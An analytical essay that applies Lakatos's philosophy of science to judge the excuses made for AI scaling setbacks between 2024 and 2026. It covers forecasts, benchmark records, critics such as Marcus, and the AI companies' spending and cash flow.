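Wolfgang Pauli's defence of the conservation of energy is a good example of a fair excuse. In beta decay, a type of radioactivity, electrons come out of the atom with a range of energies, as if some energy had vanished. Bohr was prepared to accept that energy isn't conserved in each event. In 1930 Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried the missing energy. The idea sounded desperate, and the physicist Paul Dirac was still making fun of it in 1936. But it could be tested, because it implied that the electrons' energies had a clear upper limit, and nobody knew in 1930 whether they did. By 1934 experiments supported Pauli. Physicists detected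 the neutrino itself in 1956.

Physicists could not vindicate the excuse made for Prout's idea until it was nearly a century old. Pauli's excuse passed a separate test within about four years, although nobody could yet observe the neutrino directly.

### A standard without a deadline

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected that Lakatos had to give criteria that scientists could use at the time, or else he had "told us nothing at all". The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Without one, he wrote, it is a "verbal ornament". *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) quotes the question "why not wait a bit longer?", which Feyerabend thought Lakatos could not answer.

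In a note to his essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", Lakatos replied that Kuhn and Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. He thought scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival overtakes it, but they must not deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, as long as the players don't deceive themselves about the risk. Elsewhere in the essay he asked for the scores of rival programmes to be on public display at all times.

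He added that people who stay with a degenerating programme will mostly have to do so in private. He thought journal editors should reject papers that only repeat the old position or explain away contrary evidence, and that research foundations "should refuse money".

Feyerabend also objected that the standard faces a dilemma. If funders must follow it and stop paying, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. If nobody has to act on it, it is hard to distinguish from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos answered by separating appraisal from advice, including advice to grant-giving agencies. But "should refuse money" is plainly advice, so on funding he seems to me to have chosen the first option and accepted the loss of some programmes that would have recovered.

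That loss can be large. In 1974 Lakatos's student Peter Urbach, working closely with him, judged that researchers who explained differences in average IQ between groups by their environments were running a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, which genes could not explain, and the environmental programme then had the better case. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's verdict would already have stopped funding it.

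The reply has another weakness, which Lakatos partly concedes. He says that foundations should refuse money to degenerating programmes, but also that "One can be 'wise' only after the event", and a foundation has to decide before then. He grants in a footnote that such decisions need common sense and a way to appeal, which is sensible but gives a committee little guidance.

Even so, the reply helps a funder more than it helps a philosopher. Kuhn and Feyerabend were asking for a date after which it is irrational to believe in a programme, and there may be no such date, but a funder only needs a date to stop its own funding. It can choose one by considering how soon a sound programme should show results and what else it could fund. Stopping then doesn't require the funder to claim that the programme has been refuted, and it can be a reasonable budget decision even if the funder turns out to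 be wrong about the science.

Lakatos's arrangement also works better for cheap research than for expensive research. A theorist whose grant runs out can keep working at a desk, so the idea survives in case the critics were wrong. Refusing to fund a programme that needs a new $10 billion machine for its next test comes close to ending it, unless its supporters can find a smaller test. A funder therefore has more reason to ask for a smaller test before refusing.

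I think the demand for a public record is the most useful part of the reply. A laboratory could publish every forecast with its probability, the result, and the explanation it gave for each miss. If it made ten forecasts at 70%, it should have expected about seven to come true. If only four did, each of the six excuses might sound reasonable alone, but a reader who saw them together could tell whether the laboratory had ever gone back to check one.

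### Earning patience

Lakatos judged a change to a theory mainly by what it predicts. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, also considered the theory's earlier record. He argued that a theory is worth saving after a failed prediction only if it has already made precise, unexpected predictions that came true. The changes made to save it should leave its core alone, follow from that core, and lead to something new.

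Precision matters because a vague prediction is hard to get wrong. Meehl, in work that Lakatos quotes, observed that better instruments and more data usually make a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. Psychologists often predicted only that two groups would differ, and enough data will reveal a difference between almost any two groups. Similarly, a company that forecasts that its revenue will "grow" gets little credit when it does. If it instead forecast $18–20 billion and earned $19 billion, that would be some reason to take its explanation of a later miss seriously.

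A past success justifies a funder's patience only with later claims of the same kind. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss gives a funder reason to hear the company out if it misses a later loss forecast, but not to excuse a missed revenue target.

Meehl's rule disadvantages young programmes, which have no successes yet and which Lakatos wanted to protect. The size of the request can settle much of this disagreement. Protecting the kinetic theory of heat took little more than some physicists' time. A funder can reasonably give a new idea with no record that much support, and ask for a list of risky successes before paying for a version a thousand times larger.

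### Stuck, or wrong?

A programme may also stop producing results because nobody can yet carry out the test. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones during the year. He published it in 1543, but telescopes were not good enough to show the shift until 1838, so his supporters were right to blame their instruments.

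Branahl, a philosopher at the University of Münster, argues that such programmes belong in a neutral third category, "stagnant", between progressive and degenerating. A programme is stagnant if researchers have come to see its lack of confirmed predictions as a problem, no rival is doing better, the subject is too important to abandon, and the obstacle is an outside limit, such as instruments or budgets, rather than a mistake in the theory or a badly posed question.

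Branahl's main examples come from physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Some of these theories join three of the forces of nature into one, and their effects would appear directly at energies of about 10¹⁵ GeV (a unit of particle energy). Present colliders reach roughly 10⁴ GeV. A proposed successor costing about $20 billion might reach 10⁵ GeV in some forty years, which is still ten billion times too low. He thinks the theories could be right, and their methods sound, even if nobody can confirm them for centuries.

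This excuse is fair to the physicists, who haven't necessarily done anything wrong. But it gives a funder no reason to build the collider for those particular theories, since the collider would not reach the energies needed to test them directly. It also doesn't answer Feyerabend's objection. Branahl says most disciplines have a rough idea of how long is too long, but declines to give a number.

Branahl's fourth condition is also a problem for funders, because it lists continued funding and many active researchers among the signs that a subject is too important to abandon. A funder who relied on these signs would be citing its past payments as a reason to make more. In *Intellectual inflation*, Anta (2025) describes a field as inflated when its publications, researchers and money increase but its theories become no more accurate and its predictions and explanations no better. Anta counts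 this as a form of degeneration, yet an inflated field could look healthy by the measures in Branahl's fourth condition.

The condition about an outside limit is the most useful of the four, provided that the excuse states the limit exactly. "Our telescopes can't measure a shift this small" implies that better telescopes will show the shift, while "we need a bigger machine" implies nothing definite unless it comes with a size. Needing a bigger machine also turns every failure into a request for more money, so a funder should be especially reluctant to accept that excuse without a size.

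### Four questions for an excuse

1. Did anyone state it beforehand? A laboratory can list the assumptions behind a forecast when it makes the forecast. Newton's list of simplifications did this job. An excuse that appears only after the miss may still be right, as Pauli's was, but somebody has picked it from many possible excuses because it fits, so it needs better answers to the other questions.
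2. Can somebody check it separately? If the laboratory blames late chips, there should be delivery records. Ideally the check doesn't depend on the claim that the excuse is protecting, and somebody other than the laboratory carries it out.
3. Does it predict something new? If the excuse is true, something else should follow that people would not otherwise expect, as the upper limit on the electrons' energies followed from Pauli's neutrino.
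4. By when? The answer should include a date and, where the excuse is a shortage of something, an amount. If the date passes without the result, the laboratory can't use the same excuse again without explaining why the date was wrong.

Only an unusually good excuse will meet all four criteria. I would refuse large sums to anyone whose excuse fails both the second and the third, however plausible it sounds, because nobody could ever find out that it was false.

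The laboratory that forecast 26% and got 12% might blame its grading program. Someone can check that in a week by regrading the answers by hand, and if the score comes to 25%, the excuse was fair. The laboratory might instead say that the model was too small. If it adds that a model with three times the compute will reach 26% by next June, it has made a new forecast that can also turn out wrong. If it says only that the model needs to be bigger, its claim would be equally consistent with a score of 12%, 20% or zero next June.

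## How have the excuses made for scaling turned out?

The laboratory that forecast 26% and scored 12% is made up, but the leading AI companies had several real disappointments between late 2024 and late 2025. Each time, somebody gave a reason to keep scaling, and enough time has passed to compare most of those reasons with what the models could do afterwards. That comparison doesn't cover whether the models earned back their cost.

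### Short of data, chips and power

A Bloomberg story of November 2024, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training that September on a very large model, known internally as Orion. The model fell short of the performance OpenAI wanted. It did badly on coding questions that were not in its training data, and it seemed to improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. The story also reported that Google's next version of Gemini was below expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor by less than the company had expected given its size and cost.

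These accounts came from unnamed insiders and included almost no figures. They compared the models with expectations that the companies had never published, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall was. None of the insiders claimed that test loss had departed from its scaling curve, so if they were right, the problem was in how lower loss translated into new abilities.

Two people blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a shortage of coding data. Critics had predicted such a shortage, and Marcus had named it in 2022 as one way scaling could fail. The companies had been more confident. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect data to be the obstacle. By November 2024 he was listing it among the things that could derail progress, though he still said he would bet on scaling. Outsiders couldn't check the excuse, because the companies kept their training data and internal test results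 private, and nobody gave a date by which the shortage would end.

The excuse implied that models with better coding data would code better. During 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix, rose from about 72% to 81%. This is weak evidence because models got better at most things that year. Beren (2025) offers some support in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing from experience in the field that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. The diagnosis therefore looks roughly right, but a large part of the remedy was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, not more text of the old kind. A funder who accepted the excuse in 2024 and paid only for more text might have understood the problem but funded the wrong solution.

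*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters report from the same month, gives two further explanations. Training runs use hundreds of chips and can last months, so hardware often fails, and researchers may not know how good a model is until the end. Power shortages had also held up some runs. OpenAI declined to comment. A company could support both explanations with maintenance logs and electricity records, so these excuses would be easy to check.

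### A shell game?

The most important explanation was that more compute still brought progress, but now while a model was answering rather than during training. OpenAI had released o1, which spends longer working out an answer, two months before the bad news about Orion. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In October Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the effect "a second scaling law". Nadella's remark about a new law followed in November.

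Marcus replied within days, calling the shift a shell game. He argued that the old claim about scaling had been exact enough to support a multibillion-dollar bet, while the new one was only that models would improve by some unknown amount if engineers kept adjusting something, which he summed up as "let's try it and see what happens". He added that longer thinking was expensive and that o1 was no better than GPT-4 on some problems. He guessed that it would work best in closed areas such as mathematics, where laboratories can generate plenty of reliable training data.

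Marcus gives the old scaling laws too much credit. The 2020 curves and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered only test loss, so nobody could use them to predict a model's exam results. Altman and others talked as if they could, so Marcus's complaint about them was fair, but the retreat he describes was from a claim that the research had never supported.

The better reply is that the new approach led to predictions that came true. In March 2025, Todd argued that four things would keep producing gains through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, thinking time, and the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. He also worked out where the trends would lead by the end of 2026 if they continued. When he checked in October 2026, all four were still working. About three of his figures were on track and three or four were too low. His claim had dates attached and covered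 the new uses of compute, and he published it before most of the evidence arrived.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of ability: a general index, the length of task that agents can complete, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly six months ahead. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

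A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The analysis may also have missed a change in the trend, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

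So Marcus was wrong to expect little from the new curves but right about where they would help most. The excuse itself held up well. OpenAI had published o1 before the disappointing reports, so the excuse wasn't invented to explain them. Anyone could try the model, and the excuse implied fast gains on particular kinds of task. In Lakatos's terms, the change was progressive. But the companies gave no date, so outsiders had to supply one.

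### GPT-4.5: below hopes, on the curve

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was better at writing and expressing empathy, but Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, found no substantial gain in mathematics or science, although GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

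One defense of GPT-4.5 is that it was as good as anyone should have expected. tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out within eight months of each other and probably shared much the same methods, so the differences between them mainly show the effect of extra compute. When the trend across these models is extended to ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, roughly what GPT-4.5 had, GPT-4.5's benchmark results are on the trend or slightly above it.

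Others can repeat this check because Meta published the models. But the explanation came after the fact, and it assumes that the slope for Meta's models holds for OpenAI's. If it is right, people were disappointed partly because they expected a full new generation. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much as GPT-4.

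That defends the trend but doesn't justify the purchase, because a model can perform exactly as its scaling curve predicts and still be a poor use of money. tmychow explains that most leading models had stayed smaller than GPT-4 because researchers had found much cheaper ways to improve performance.

### GPT-5: a smaller model and a forecast

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and many people took it as proof that scaling had ended. Transformer reports that pre-training a GPT-5 in line with earlier generations would have taken about 10^27 operations. OpenAI used fewer operations than it had for GPT-4.5. The launch also went badly. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* describes people in Washington quickly deciding that the model was a failure and that AI would not improve much more, even though GPT-5's more powerful versions were the best in their classes. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* calls GPT-5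 mainly a product release, a family of models with a router that picks one for each request.

The fullest explanation came from outside the company, in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, laboratories typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a laboratory could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, for example by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals and lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

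Epoch AI then predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training could be scaled up with little extra compute because it was such a small part of the total. If it began at a hundredth of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every four months, as one estimate had it, it would match pre-training in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training would mean multiplying most of the total compute, and laboratories would have to return to larger budgets. Epoch AI also said the forecast could prove wrong for reasons such as a shortage of good data or training tasks.

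Of all the explanations in this period, this one comes closest to what a funder should want, because it names a model and a direction and lists its own weak points. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took first place on Epoch's general index with a score of 166. GPT-5 scored about 150, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scored about 130. The index therefore rose about 16 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, compared with about 20 in the 14 months before it. People who thought GPT-5 marked the end of progress were wrong. But the score doesn't confirm the forecast about compute, because a model can score higher without a larger training run.

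### Sutskever's age of scaling

Ilya Sutskever's remarks carried more weight than a journalist's would, because he had done as much as anyone to start the race for scale. In November 2024 he told Hu and Tong that results from larger pre-training runs had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery". A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 instead. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he now counted 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, give or take a few years. These are a well-placed person's impressions, and a funder shouldn't treat them as measurements.

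Sutskever also did not say that progress would stop. He expected researchers to need both new ideas and large computers. Progress in 2026 is consistent with that view and with the opposite one, because laboratories kept adding both. In mid-2026 Transformer reported little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Sutskever has an interest in the matter too. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue an alternative he declined to describe in 2024, so his investors have also agreed to wait for a breakthrough, and they have less information to judge by than OpenAI's investors do.

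### Scoring the forecasts

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, began asking readers to forecast where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI then compared 421 people's forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks; 1.0 is a human expert's level | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
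| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecaster was almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less, so a sceptic would have expected them to overshoot badly. Some of them had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped to 24%.

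In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from a wider range of people over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Todd himself had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025. Models had already passed his 32% forecast for FrontierMath by the end of that year, when they scored 40%, and in September 2026 they reached 94%, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. He did better on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which agents reached in April, and his guess of six hours looked on track.

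He gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also misread how scores move on new benchmarks. On a logarithmic curve, the step from 2% to 4% is as big as the step from 10% to 20%, so a tiny score can be a sign that a large one is near.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with Anthropic's Claude. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann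 Hypothesis*).

The industry's own promises did worse. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Early in 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced a "digital labor revolution" of AI agents. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes what arrived instead, including an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website. Todd's rule is that what company leaders promise in six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months. A funder could apply that correction to the next promise, though Todd worked it out over 18 months and it may not hold for promises about 2030.

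Scored forecasts also favour abilities that are easy to score, and reinforcement learning improves fastest on benchmarks that can be marked automatically. The record is therefore better evidence about mathematics and coding than about abilities such as managing a team or judging a lawsuit.

### How much of it was scale?

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of scale, because laboratories were adding compute, finding better methods and collecting better data at the same time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the causes for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, adjusted it for guessing, and converted it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They then fitted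 an equation with terms for training compute, period of release and company, and treated whatever these terms did not explain as specific to the model.

Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Better methods shared across the industry were worth as much as 7.5 times the compute over the whole period. But the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Comparing the best model at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with GPT-4.5 at the end, the equation attributes the gain like this:

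| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues' headline finding, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. They used an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. tmychow's figure of a tenfold increase over GPT-4, combined with Transformer's figures for the GPT series, suggests something nearer 10^26, about 40 times less. Putting the lower number into the same equation cuts the contribution of compute from 2.9 to about 1.7, which is two-thirds of the gain. It also removes nearly all of the odd penalty of 1.3 that made GPT-4.5 look unusually wasteful. This is rough, because correcting the data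 would also change the fitted slope. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any of the website's estimates, compute was still the largest factor.

Another of their results should interest a funder more than the headline one. Among the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half. Some of that drop may come from errors in the estimated compute of closed models, which flatten a fitted line, but diminishing returns in ability would also produce a drop like this.

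The study also stops before most of the progress that people now argue about. It leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had figures for the compute they use while reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had excluded, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 also suggests a smaller role for scale. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period, yet some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller ones.

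The gains came from both ideas and compute. GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Researchers used the money to run experiments and find out which methods worked. Many methods also help only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer design that all the leading language models use and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more when a laboratory has more compute.

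Extra pre-training may also give a model potential that only later training brings out. That is one reading of the results in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Models fresh from pre-training often scored lower than rivals that had used less compute, but after post-training, the best performance at each level of compute rose steadily with compute. If that reading is right, a disappointing base model like Orion is poor evidence about how much its compute helped.

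Estimates of how fast methods improve differ enormously. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the yearly fall in compute needed for a given result at threefold or fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much higher rate, and gives a range of twofold to 200-fold for the coming year. Part of the gap arises because MIRI measures how quickly small models catch up with what larger ones could already do, which is faster than progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern. Over the period they studied, the compute that a major developer needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, but the fall was about 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

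The name "algorithmic progress" adds to the confusion. Epoch AI calls it a bit of a misnomer in *The least understood driver of AI progress* because some of the gains come from better data, as Beren also argues. If an estimate has only two categories, compute and everything else, all gains not explained by compute are labeled algorithmic, including those from better data.

The recoveries of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence that continued investment in AI, including compute, kept producing new abilities. They are much weaker evidence that scale alone was enough, because the largest single change was a new way of training. Someone who in November 2024 had only paid for a pre-training run ten times the size of Orion might well have been disappointed again. An outsider could separate the effect of scale from that of new methods only if a laboratory trained models of several sizes with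 the same methods, as Meta more or less did with Llama 3, and then did the same with the new methods.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics also made predictions in these years, and they also had to explain misses.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Missed; later reworded |
| Marcus, 2022: AI will need new techniques besides larger language models | None | Met, for most of the gains since late 2024 |
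| Marcus, November 2024: longer thinking will work best in areas such as mathematics | None | Met |
| Marcus, February 2025: longer thinking is probably not enough to rescue generative AI | None | Missed for mathematics and coding; open for reliability |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Coveney and Succi, July 2025: scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science | None | Open; reasoning models fall outside it |

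Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" a few months before OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes the earlier article's two central paragraphs, where he argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension and that the scaling laws "might not hold forever". The second claim is true of any trend, so no result could have disproved it.

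In early 2025, Marcus graded his own essay in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He counts it as a success that pure scaling had not produced AGI and that the industry had needed new techniques. These points are fair, but they defend a narrower claim than the essay's title, which was about deep learning, and the models that made the next leap were deep-learning systems. He concedes that one more huge advance came after the essay, and says he had been agnostic about how many there would be. He also counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in favour of his preferred approach, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, because simple rules check some of its answers during training. That is a very loose reading of his approach. To his credit, he admits that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work.

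By the end of 2025 Marcus thought he had won. His *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* cites the leading researchers who had come round to his view at that year's NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. Their agreement is some evidence, but it is evidence about opinion, and Epoch AI's measurements a few months later showed abilities improving faster than before.

Marcus's yearly predictions are easier to score because they have a date. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Several were that a known problem would persist, for example that language models would still be unreliable, and such predictions usually come true over twelve months. A stronger one concerned a list of tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He said that no system had solved more than four of them, which others could check.

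*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores forecasts made in a harder format. In each of five areas, including games, logistics and mathematics, the forecaster had named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and another with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If it did all ten, that would show she had been too cautious. Marcus's score of 16 out of 17 might also mean that his forecasts were too cautious.

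Marcus's clearest miss was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the kind of progress that followed. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". When Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician had guided it for months, and that the proof did not mean AGI had arrived. This is a decent excuse by the usual questions. Alpöge's guidance is on record, and the claim about working alone implies that a model without such a guide will fail on problems of similar difficulty. That prediction still needs a date, because otherwise any success by an unaided model could be dismissed as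 an easier problem.

Coveney and Succi make the most mathematical case that scaling will hit a wall. They treat test loss like the error in a computer simulation. In a standard random-sampling method, error falls with the square root of the number of samples (an exponent of 0.5), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the work. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous for language models, the same cut takes 10^10 times the work. They conclude that scaling can't raise the models' reliability to scientific standards with any reasonable amount of computing.

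The paper's arithmetic is right, but its comparison between simulations and language models is doubtful, as the paper acknowledges. A simulation with zero error is perfect, whereas a language model with very low loss may simply have memorised its training text. A slightly wrong guess about the next word also often does no harm. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a bigger problem for the argument. The paper takes its exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, and with their compute exponent of 0.05, the 70-fold increase in compute between the two models would have cut the loss by only about 19%. Yet Marcus himself describes GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in almost every way. If a small exponent meant that scaling had hit a wall, GPT-4 should not have improved so much.

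They also limit their argument to plain language models and exclude reasoning models, which were already overtaking plain ones. Within 16 months, a reasoning system had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, with a computer checking the proof. Their narrower claim, that getting better at predicting text will never be enough for science, may still be correct, but they give no score or date that would disprove it.

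## Do weak profits and productivity now hide later gains?

By late 2026, AI's abilities had beaten most forecasts, but most of the companies building data centres were spending more cash than they took in, and output per hour in American business was growing at about its average rate since the 1940s. Defenders of the spending answer that large gains often follow years of poor figures. Economists have developed a careful version of this argument, but it concerns the people who use a technology, and those who pay to build it may fare quite differently.

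### What the builders spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Capital spending is money for things that last several years, such as buildings and chips. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025. Its plan also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so not all of the total is for AI.

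A profitable company can have negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) because it pays for a server up front but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the server's expected life. Between July and September 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. It still made a profit of $26.2 billion, partly because it deducted only $8.4 billion for depreciation (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation will rise for years as Alphabet begins deducting the cost of the new equipment.

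| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon's quarterly figure comes from Dong's *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, and Microsoft's and Meta's come from their own results. A single quarter can mislead. Alphabet lost $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter to items such as unpaid bills, taxes and a growing stock of hardware, but its free cash flow over twelve months was still $19.7 billion. Amazon's problem is more persistent. Its twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in September 2025 to −$42.4 billion a year later, according to Amazon (2026). It borrowed to cover the gap, and its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion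 in nine months.

The same results contain the best evidence for the defence. Sales at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew 39% in a year to $46 billion a quarter, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google's cloud sales doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). In July, Andy Jassy had said only that AWS would become a trillion-dollar business "in the future". He now said it would take five to ten years, and forecast growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years at 40% would nearly double AWS's sales. Its results should show by early 2029 whether the growth forecast was right.

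### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the loss was about $13.5 billion including pay in shares. It also reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it receives, about 80% above its earlier forecast.

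OpenAI expects revenue to rise from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Its annualized revenue, the current pace of sales multiplied up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not changed for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Starting 2027 at that pace, OpenAI would have to grow by about 12% every month to take in $105 billion, and would end the year with annualized revenue of about $190 billion. It has grown that fast before, including a rise of about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. But it recently missed its own quarterly projections by nearly 20%, and in October it reported annualized revenue $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier.

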